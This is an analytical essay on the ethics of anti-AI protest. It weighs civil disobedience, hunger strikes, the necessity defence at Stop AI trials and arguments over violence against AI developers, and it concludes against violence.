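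- How many members reached their view before they joined, and from different sources? Only those people add much to one another's evidence.
- Could she state the best opposing argument well enough that an opponent would accept it as his own? If she knows it only from her friends' rebuttals, she has not yet looked outside.
- How does the group explain why its critics disagree? "This engineer used the wrong figure for the rock" is a claim about one person that can turn out to be false. "They are all bought" would fit any critic whatever he said.
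- What did members say in advance would make them less worried, and did anyone become less worried when it happened? At an AI company, the matching question is what result would make the staff more worried, and whether they would be allowed to publish it.
- What happened to the last person who changed her mind? If she lost her friends, her housing or her funding, others may be keeping quiet.
- Can strangers check the group's claims? The code proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would require researchers to share their work publicly, so that people who don't trust them can still challenge it.
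- Is there anybody outside the group whose disagreement would make her stop and think?

The last question matters because some people give up their community's beliefs after coming to trust one outsider. Nguyen tells the story of Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead American white nationalists. At college a Jewish student kept inviting him to Sabbath dinners, and over several years Black gave up the beliefs he was raised with. The resident could take an easier first step by asking one of the ninety engineers to go through the measurements with her.

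## Does law-breaking protest need less evidence than defensive force?

Suppose the resident leaves the foreman alone and instead chains the gate of the building site shut, sits down in front of it and waits for the police. She has broken the law and delayed the company's work by a morning, but she has injured nobody, and the company can cut the chain. Philosophers call this kind of protest civil disobedience. The standard definition, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. On his account, the protester appeals to her fellow citizens' sense of justice and shows her respect for law in general by accepting the penalty.

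Other philosophers consider a wider range of law-breaking than Rawls did. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), defines civil disobedience as any deliberate breach of law by which someone sincerely communicates her condemnation of a law or policy and seeks lasting change. The protester may keep her plans secret, use limited force or try to avoid punishment. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that even "uncivil" disobedience is sometimes justified. It may be covert, evasive or violent, such as secretly helping slaves to escape. Wider definitions of protest separate it less clearly from defensive force, so the claim that protesters need less evidence is most plausible for the kind of protest Rawls had in mind.

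### Asking for a dispute to be examined

The argument for a lower standard goes like this:

1. A person needs more evidence for a graver act, as Guerrero argues, and more again if others could not correct her mistake.
2. A resident who openly blocks the gate for a morning does little harm, and she leaves it to the town and its courts to decide whether the dam is dangerous.
3. A resident who injures the foreman does grave and lasting harm, and she acts as if the engineers had already settled their dispute in her favour.
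4. So she needs less evidence to block the gate than to injure the foreman.

The resident still needs some evidence, or any baseless fear would justify closing a clinic. She should be able to show that the danger deserves a serious hearing and has not had one. Ten qualified engineers who put the chance of a burst at 50% are enough to show that it deserves a hearing. Whether it has had one depends on whether anybody independent of the company has weighed the engineers' reasons. If a fair public inquiry has weighed and rejected them, she has a much weaker case for another blockade.

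Rawls himself gives a reason for doubt, since he thought civil disobedience suited plain injustices, such as denying a minority the vote. He preferred to leave most disputes about economic policy to ordinary politics, because they depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and on statistics that reasonable people read differently. Claims about a contested threat also depend on speculative beliefs and disputed evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, the AI researcher David Krueger has suggested that people may come to see one jailed protester as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is imperfect because anyone on Parks's bus could see the rule she was protesting against, while a future catastrophe can't be observed in advance.

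The resident can answer by protesting about something easier to verify. Whether or not the rock is sound, the company is raising the wall without an outside review or the consent of the people below it. In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), the legal scholar Daniel Markovits defends law-breaking that makes a democracy reconsider a question it has not properly debated, rather than imposing an answer. A protester with that aim can be right that the town should have examined the dam even if the dam is safe.

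The argument from symmetry, which counted heavily against private force, also does not defeat a lower standard for protest. If people who fear AI may hold a sit-in at a laboratory, people who fear delay may hold one at the regulator's office. A society can tolerate both sit-ins, but it could not tolerate both sides maiming each other's employees.

### What a blockade costs

Suppose the resident's blockade keeps 200 workers from their jobs for four hours, a loss of 800 hours. Suppose also that, if the dam is dangerous, the blockade has one chance in a thousand of leading to a review that stops it. If a burst would drown a thousand people, blockading a dangerous dam saves one life on average, or about 350,000 hours for someone with 40 years left. On these invented figures, the expected hours saved exceed the hours lost if the chance of a burst is above about 0.23%, which is lower than even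 the ninety engineers' estimate. The similar calculation for injuring the foreman gave a threshold of about 17%.

The required probability rises with the harm a protest causes. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, on four days, and prosecutors put the delay to vehicles at about 50,000 hours. A protest that caused that much delay, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would need a probability of about 14%. Neither way of pooling the hundred engineers' estimates gives a figure close to that. The calculation also leaves out people such as a driver on her way to hospital, who may have had nothing to do with the policy.

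It also doesn't compare the blockade with a lawful protest. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes a protest in March 2026, when nearly 200 people demonstrated outside Anthropic and then marched to OpenAI and xAI. If a march is as likely as a blockade to bring about a review, the 800 hours lost to the blockade achieve nothing extra. Protesters often reply that the press ignores marches. They may be right, but they need evidence for this, separate from any evidence that the dam is dangerous.

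Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has blockaded OpenAI. Its own notice lists two blockades at an entrance and one on a road in September and October 2024. On 22 February 2025, members chained OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could keep protesting on a public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday, so the blockade probably did OpenAI little harm. But a chained door can be dangerous in a fire, and that risk to the people inside is the same whether or not the protesters are right about AI.

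Property damage ranges from paint that washes off to the destruction of equipment that a company cannot replace. Painting a warning on the dam is a way of addressing the town, but wrecking the machinery so that work cannot continue is defensive force, even if nobody is hurt, and must meet the usual conditions for it. Most acts are easier to classify by their effects than by the protester's account of her motives.

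### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike on a pavement usually breaks no law, and the person it harms has chosen it. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI who had already left the group, stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on the company to stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, soon began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Thubron (2025), in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, reports that Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too.

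According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi ended his hunger strike after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, while Sheremet carried on. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that neither company responded.

Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic in late November 2026. Elliot Callender, who is 22, reached his tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). He is protesting against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each version is better at making the next. He says he will stop if any one of eight conditions is met (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). One is that Anthropic puts the warning "AI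 might kill everyone" on all its products. Another is that it halts its AI research and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He will also stop if his health falls below limits he has set. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast.

Hunger strikers arguably need little evidence, because a competent adult may risk his own health for a cause that others think mistaken. But a hunger strike also puts pressure on other people. "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days," Callender said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. This pressure partly leaves the judgement to the public, because the company would have little to worry about if people found his fear absurd.

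Some of the pressure instead comes from the dread of being responsible for a death. That dread grows with the striker's suffering, however strong or weak his evidence is. A man who starved himself to make Anthropic work faster would cause just as much of it. The company can still refuse, as it did in 2025, so the strike is not coercive in the way that an attack is. But the pressure is a reason to look at what the striker demands. A warning label would tell customers about a danger that Anthropic has already described to investors in its share prospectus, according to TechSpot, and the company could publish one while experts still disagree. Halting all research would treat much of their dispute as settled. Callender needs little evidence to ask for either measure, but Anthropic needs much more to agree to the halt.

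A hunger striker should also weigh the evidence with some care for his own sake, since he may die for a mistake. Limits on the strike to protect his health are sensible for that reason, and his supporters should not urge him to exceed them.

### The necessity defence

Protesters who stand trial often plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. California's standard jury instruction puts the burden on the defendant. She must show it to be more likely than not that

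- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A protester has to prove that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary to prevent a serious harm, not that AI will probably kill everyone. A jury could accept that a 10% chance of extinction is such a harm without deciding whether 10% is the right figure. The other requirements are harder to meet. She must explain why there was an emergency that Saturday, why legal methods would not have been enough, and how chaining a door would prevent extinction.

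Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Before the trial, the group said on social media that it would be the first time "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat". Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but that a court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn said she was "willing to accept the consequences", the attitude Rawls expected, although she contested the charges. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor, testified for her about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe.

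The jury convicted her in 2026 of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. In June he sentenced her to 14 days in jail, reduced to seven by custody credits, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began the sentence on 14 August.

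ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Kaufmyn was surprised, given Russell's testimony. But jurors do not give reasons, and they could have believed every word he said and still convicted her, because he could not show that she had run out of lawful options. After the trial she said that Stop AI was turning its attention to the city's legislators, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That is a reasonable plan, and it is also what a prosecutor would call an adequate legal alternative.

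### How climate protesters have fared

Climate protesters have tried this defence for longer and with stronger evidence, since scientists overwhelmingly agree that the danger is real, but they have usually lost. American judges often refuse to let the jury consider necessity. The leading federal case, *United States v. Schoon* (1991), concerned people who disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. The appeals court held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. It reasoned partly that protesters can always petition Congress and that such a protest is unlikely to end the harm by itself.

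State courts have sometimes been more willing to allow the necessity defence. Ken Ward, who closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, won a new trial in 2019 because the trial judge had barred the defence. The appeals court thought that a jury could weigh his evidence that civil disobedience had brought change before. In 2021 the state's supreme court let George Taylor, a minister who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil, argue that he had tried lawful methods and found them useless. In Minnesota, three protesters who shut down pipelines won the right to argue necessity, but in 2018, before they could present the defence, the judge acquitted them for lack of proof of damage.

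In England, the general defence of necessity requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury, which most protesters cannot show. For a time they had more success with a separate defence to criminal damage, which covers people who honestly believe they are protecting other property. In 2008 a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged the chimney of the Kingsnorth power station, after the NASA climate scientist James Hansen gave evidence for them. Judges have since narrowed what protesters may argue. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that a protester's beliefs about climate change were irrelevant to another defence, which depends on whether the owner would have consented to the damage.

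English juries can still acquit. Prospect, a British magazine, explains that no judge may direct a jury to convict and that nobody may punish jurors for acquitting against the law and the evidence. In 2021 a London jury cleared six people who had damaged Shell's headquarters, although the judge had told the jurors that there was no defence in law. An acquittal like that shows that the jurors sympathised with the defendants, but not what they thought about the climate.

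### Can a jury hear the experts disagree?

Jurors often have to choose between rival experts, so expert disagreement alone does not keep a question from a jury. An American judge considering a necessity defence normally asks only whether the defendant has, for each requirement, some evidence that a reasonable jury could accept. One well-qualified witness may be enough on the danger itself. Judges usually exclude the defence because the defendant has no evidence on imminence, legal alternatives or the effect of the act, and the experts' dispute then does not affect the verdict.

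Russell's two appearances in 2026 show how relevance limits expert testimony. He could testify for Kaufmyn because her own reasons were at issue. Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI concerned the company's promises to remain a nonprofit, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk still mentioned his fears to the jury.

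A criminal trial is a poor place to settle whether a threat exists. Twelve jurors hear a few witnesses chosen by the two sides and decide whether one person is guilty. A legislative inquiry is better for a protester who wants the danger examined, because it can call far more experts and order someone to act on its findings.

### Protest that aims to prevent

The case for a lower standard assumes that protesters want to persuade, but some say they want to stop the harm themselves. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes an activist who claims a right to take "nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat to our lives". Krueger, who was urging people to take non-violent action, told Kaufmyn's supporters that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Both use the language of self-defence. The objection is that if a blockade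 is a way of disarming an attacker, it is a milder form of defensive force and does not differ in principle from sabotage or worse.

A rule like the one in *Schoon* makes the problem worse. A protester who says that she only wanted to draw attention to the danger has admitted that her act would not avert it, so she has an incentive to claim that she was preventing a disaster. That claim weakens her moral case, because she needs much better evidence to justify preventing a disaster by herself than to justify asking others to look into the danger.

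One reply is to judge the act by its effects, whatever the protester calls it, and ask whether the public could still hear her out, decide that she is wrong and carry on. After a morning's blockade it could, because the workers can go back in and the dam or laboratory is unchanged. If she has destroyed equipment that would take years to replace, or hurt the people who know how to build it, the public has lost that choice. Thousands of people who sealed a laboratory for a year would also have imposed their answer on everyone else, even if they did it peacefully.

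This makes the line a matter of degree. Critics may rightly regard that as a concession, but the argument for a lower standard never needed a sharp line. A protester needs more evidence the more harm she does and the more she takes the decision away from others. The sealed laboratory would require far stronger evidence than the Saturday sit-in, and maiming a researcher would require stronger evidence still, because the injury could not be undone after a change of mind.

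Prevention can even protect other people's power to decide. In March 2017 fifteen activists stopped a British government flight from leaving Stansted Airport to deport about 60 people, some of whom later won the right to stay in the country. The delay gave tribunals time to reach decisions that would have come too late for anyone already abroad. (The Court of Appeal quashed the activists' convictions in 2021 because prosecutors had chosen the wrong offence, but it agreed that they had no defence of necessity.) Similarly, if a court were due to rule on the dam on Friday and the company planned to fill the reservoir on Thursday, the resident could block the gate for a day on modest evidence, because she would be keeping the question open until the court ruled.

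A court or regulator is seldom about to rule on whether an AI company may build its next system, so a blockade meant to halt work until a ruling has no natural end. Protesters could ask for a ruling and stop when they get one, even if it goes against them. If they would carry on regardless, they have already decided the question themselves, and they need enough evidence to justify that.

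## What have people who fear AI catastrophe said about violence?

Some protesters say that AI companies are holding a gun to everyone's head, but limit themselves to sit-ins and hunger strikes. Critics argue that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would attack the people building it, so those who only protest must not believe what they say.

### The consistency charge

The argument, which has circulated online for several years, goes roughly as follows:

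1. People who fear an AI catastrophe say that AI companies are likely to kill everyone.
2. It is permissible, and perhaps a duty, to use violence to stop someone from killing everyone.
3. Violence against the people who build AI would help to stop them.
4. So anyone who believed the first claim would use violence or support it.
5. The people who make the claim condemn violence.
6. So they don't believe it.

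The first premise is false for the many worried researchers whose estimates are nearer 10% than 90%. The step to the fourth line is also weak, because people often fail to do what they think they should. For example, someone who thinks he should give most of his money to the poor but doesn't is not lying about how bad poverty is.

The argument would also imply that far too many people are insincere. Yudkowsky points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread and destroy their cities did not attack the owners of uranium mines. They worked for an international agreement, because an attack would not have solved the problem. By the same argument, people who think that delaying AI will cause millions of deaths would be insincere unless they attacked the people who want to slow it down.

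Some critics conclude instead that worried people secretly favour violence and condemn it only for appearances. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), describes a trap in which others must stop worried people if they support violence and can ignore them if they oppose it. Another argument is that a belief which could justify violence must be false, or at least that nobody should voice it. Yudkowsky rightly calls this an appeal to consequences. A frightened resident might do something terrible if she thought a dam would burst, but that doesn't make the dam any safer.

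In their most important replies, people who fear AI catastrophe deny the second or third premise. Some argue that violence would not work, others that it would make a catastrophe more likely, and others that it would be wrong even if it worked.

### Would violence work?

Yudkowsky mainly replies that the strength of the belief doesn't matter if the act cannot succeed. He asks how certain a parent must be that her child has terminal cancer before she starts killing puppies. No degree of certainty would be enough, since killing puppies does not cure cancer. In the earlier calculation of lives and probabilities, the act's chance of working would be zero.

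He gives several reasons for thinking that attacks on AI developers are like this. Superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other, so a ban has to hold everywhere. If one company closed, its researchers would join its rivals, who would also buy the chips it had planned to use. No researcher holds an indispensable secret, and if one stopped work, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns against coal, in which closing one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He thinks stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, but only slightly delay everyone's death. He asks critics whether, if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company, they would conclude that superintelligence would never arrive.

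This is a good answer to critics who never explain how an attack is supposed to help. Its weak point is the concession that everyone would die slightly later, since someone might value a short delay for giving governments time to act. But the delay would be useful only if governments remained as willing to act as they were before, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Would it make a catastrophe more likely?

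*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack of April 2026, lists 18 reasons why violence would fail or backfire. Several concern politics. Officials would avoid anyone associated with the cause, and public debate about AI would move into closed meetings run by defence agencies. China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably stop dealing with the movement, though an agreement between China and the United States may be the only way to control the danger.

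Other reasons concern how violence would affect the companies. Frightened executives might hurry to finish their systems and could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits. Staff who raised concerns would look like potential traitors. Leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and quick decisions also tend to rise during crises, and the most cautious researchers might leave the field to avoid the stigma.

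If even some of this is right, then contrary to the consistency charge, people who are surer of the danger have more reason to oppose violence. Suppose, using invented figures, that only a treaty can prevent extinction and that an attack lowers the chance of a treaty by a tenth of a percentage point. In a world of 8 billion people, someone who puts the chance of extinction without a treaty at 10% should expect the attack to cause 800,000 deaths on average, while someone who puts it at 90% should expect 7.2 million.

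The essay offers predictions and little evidence for them. In a reply to readers, its writer explained that they had left out the strongest opposing case for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That caution is understandable, but without that case readers cannot judge how well the predictions would stand up to an informed critic. The worry about stigma has some historical support. A small number of environmentalists, mostly by damaging property, gave rise to the word "ecoterrorist", which has coloured the public image of an overwhelmingly peaceful movement.

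### The record of violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky also appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in countries with working police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which members of Stop AI like to cite. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to size, since far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed group, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

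These findings apply only loosely to AI. The campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, not to ban a technology. Each had at least a thousand participants, so the comparison is weak evidence about one person acting alone. Organisers may also choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning, which would make it look more effective than it is. Chenoweth has since found that both methods have become less successful. Of the campaigns since 2010, fewer than 34% of the nonviolent ones and about 8% of the violent ones succeeded.

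The political scientist Max Abrahms studied something closer to an isolated attack. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he examined 28 groups on the United States' list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only three of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians consistently failed. These were still organisations with members and money, and often had very ambitious goals.

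Orazani and co-authors (2021) combined experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some made up, and then rated their support for the cause. Nonviolent protest increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Violent protest had an average effect close to zero (−0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12), so the experiments don't show that it reduces support. They also measured opinions just after people read an article, which may differ from how a legislature reacts to an attack on a particular person. Journals may also be more willing to publish studies that find nonviolence effective.

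Studies of real voters have had mixed results. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white Americans who lived nearby towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones moved them towards the Democrats. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. Both studies concern unrest involving many people with a visible grievance, which is very different from an attack on an executive.

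On balance, peaceful campaigns have a better record than violent ones, and isolated attacks on individuals have rarely won the policies the attackers wanted. But the evidence doesn't show that violence always backfires, so it is risky to rest the whole case against violence on whether it works.

### Would the objections survive if violence did work?

Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". The only exception he makes is the state's enforcement of the law. He explains that people who worry about AI usually emphasise that violence is ineffective, since this is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. Critics reply that anyone who says only that violence doesn't work would use it if it did. Mowshowitz thinks this standard is absurd because people do not normally have to list the crimes they would refuse to commit in imaginary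 circumstances.

He is right that staying silent on this point is not an admission. But it is still reasonable to ask, as a question of ethics, what someone should think if violence did work. The replies about effectiveness and backfire can't answer that question, because both deny the third premise, which the question assumes is true. Only an objection to the second premise could still apply.

Mowshowitz states his objection without exceptions, which is hard to defend. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 committed political violence, and few people now condemn them for it. But an opponent of violence against AI developers doesn't need such a broad rule. The arguments from caution, from what an attacker could justify to her victim, and from symmetry between the two sides depend on qualified people disagreeing about whether a threat exists, not on whether violence works. If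 everyone competent to judge agreed that a particular person was about to kill everyone, these arguments would no longer apply, and the ordinary conditions on defensive force would determine whether violence was justified.

Yudkowsky has another reason for rejecting violence. When critics asked whether he would support terrorism if it were practical, he denied having said that he would and pointed them to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that breaking the rules will benefit everyone. It concludes that someone who feels certain a terrible act will save the world should suspect her own reasoning and keep to the rule against the act, even when breaking it seems right. This reason would still apply if violence merely appeared to work, because he tells people to distrust that appearance.

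The same distrust should apply to some extent to his belief that AI will kill everyone, but others can correct a published belief before it hurts anyone. If his rule is wrong about a particular case, following it also does little harm, provided he is right that the act would not have helped.

The replies about effectiveness may be more useful for dissuading a would-be attacker. Someone who thinks the stakes override morality will not be persuaded by hearing that violence is immoral, but might listen to the argument that it would not save anybody.

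### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

Critics often answer that Yudkowsky has already endorsed violence. In March 2023 he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. He wanted governments to track sales of the specialised chips used for it and to enforce the halt against countries that had not signed up. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

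He did not call for private attacks. He says opponents invented quotations in which he called for bombing or "nuking" data centres. He also says conventional weapons would be enough as a last resort. He once speculated about a treaty that two powers would enforce with nuclear weapons, but has since withdrawn the remark and apologised.

Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal involves force, but he distinguishes it from private violence, saying that people can predict and avoid the force he proposes. A taxpayer knows that she will be left alone if she pays her taxes, but she cannot learn the rules of every stranger who might decide that she is dangerous. Under the treaty he wants, the chips would sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and a government planning a secret data centre would know in advance what would happen. He wants the warning to be blunt because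 wars have started when one government misread another's threats.

This helps explain why people find a call for a law less threatening than a call for street violence. It also fits Bolinger's account of mistaken defence, since a published treaty could make a secret data centre a public signal of aggression, something a private attacker cannot do.

Predictability alone doesn't justify a strike, though. An unjust law can be predictable, as Yudkowsky admits, and some governments use force capriciously. People working in the data centre might not know that it was illegal. The governments could also be wrong about the threat, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons. A treaty therefore needs good publicity, inspections, a chance for the accused government to answer, and enough agreement about the danger to persuade states to sign. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is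 tiny may reasonably find Yudkowsky's proposal frightening, because it accepts a risk of nuclear war to prevent something she does not expect. Because her objection is to a policy, governments can debate it before any strike.

### What the campaign groups allow

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, rejects violence and all illegal activity. Stop AI breaks the law in its blockades but has had a policy of nonviolence from the start, and it counts property damage as violence. Both groups therefore rule out all defensive force. There are practical reasons to count property damage as violence, since fires can kill people nobody meant to hurt, owners may use force to defend their property, and the public tends to see sabotage as violent whatever a group calls it.

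In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders. The group said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, that he had renounced nonviolence, and that it had told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. He then disappeared. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices, and another campaigner against AI phoned companies' security teams to warn them. No attack followed. A group's rules cannot restrain someone who has abandoned them, but in this case they did give the other members a clear point at which to call the police.

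On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to a gate. According to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), nobody was injured, and local and federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes. They say he then threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters.

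He pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis, that prosecutors had overcharged him, and that he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026)). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to get treatment instead of a trial. The defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but that it was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

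San Francisco police arrested two other people after a second incident near the house two days later. The press first described it as another attack, but OpenAI said it had no connection to Altman, so it was not evidence of a violent movement.

The April case is poor evidence for the consistency charge. If the defence is right, the attack came from an illness rather than from following a belief to its logical conclusion. If the prosecutors are right, one person acted violently on a fear that very many people share. Thousands of AI researchers think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, and almost none of them has hurt anybody.

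### Do the warnings share the blame?

After the attack, Weiss-Blatt and another commentator blamed warnings about extinction. The other commentator, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that it had to stop.

The claim that the warnings help to cause violence is separate from the claim that people should therefore stop making them. The first is plausible but hard to test from a single case. Mowshowitz reports that the accused man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, none of them an explicit call for violence, and that he had no formal role in the group. What he read there may have influenced him, or he may have joined because he was already afraid, and the messages fit either explanation.

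Some critics use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes violence by somebody more likely without calling for it. Opponents of the term call it unfalsifiable because, after any attack, a critic can find earlier speech that resembles the attacker's views. Researchers could in principle compare what many attackers and non-attackers had read, but one arrest does not provide enough data for that.

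The second claim does not follow from the first. If the warnings are accurate, suppressing them could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. Doctors publish the side effects of vaccines even though a frightened person might attack a nurse. The demand for silence would also have to apply to both sides. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI have called for violence against people who delay it, arguing that delay kills patients AI might have cured. The AI critic Gary Marcus said in April that an investor had called for violence against him.

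PauseAI condemned the attack and said that it offers the peaceful path and that a thriving pause movement helps avoid such extreme situations. Mowshowitz agrees that a group is not responsible for everyone who posts on its server, but thinks this answer risked inflaming matters. The group's argument has some merit, since people with a lawful way to act on their fears have less reason to despair, but it can also sound like a warning of what will happen if the group fails.

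Mowshowitz asks campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that developers brought an attack on themselves or that violence is inevitable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drew attention to campaigners' use of the word "traitor", which Mowshowitz also avoids. But Mowshowitz defends stating a high probability of extinction, if the speaker believes it, and saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. He contrasts the latter with calling anyone who tries to build it a mass murderer.

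The ethics of defence makes a matching distinction. People who forecast extinction are claiming that there is a danger. Calling AI developers murderers also implies that particular people mean to kill, or at least have lost their right not to be harmed. The evidence for the forecast does not support this, since most AI developers, like the careful driver, mean no harm. A campaigner who calls them murderers is therefore saying something false, and it is the claim a would-be attacker most needs to believe.

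Campaigners can reduce the risk without lowering their estimates. They can say how uncertain the estimates are, explain why an attack would be both wrong and useless, and tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. Critics have a responsibility too, because telling worried people that they would be violent if they were sincere repeats the second and third premises to an audience that may include someone unstable enough to accept them.
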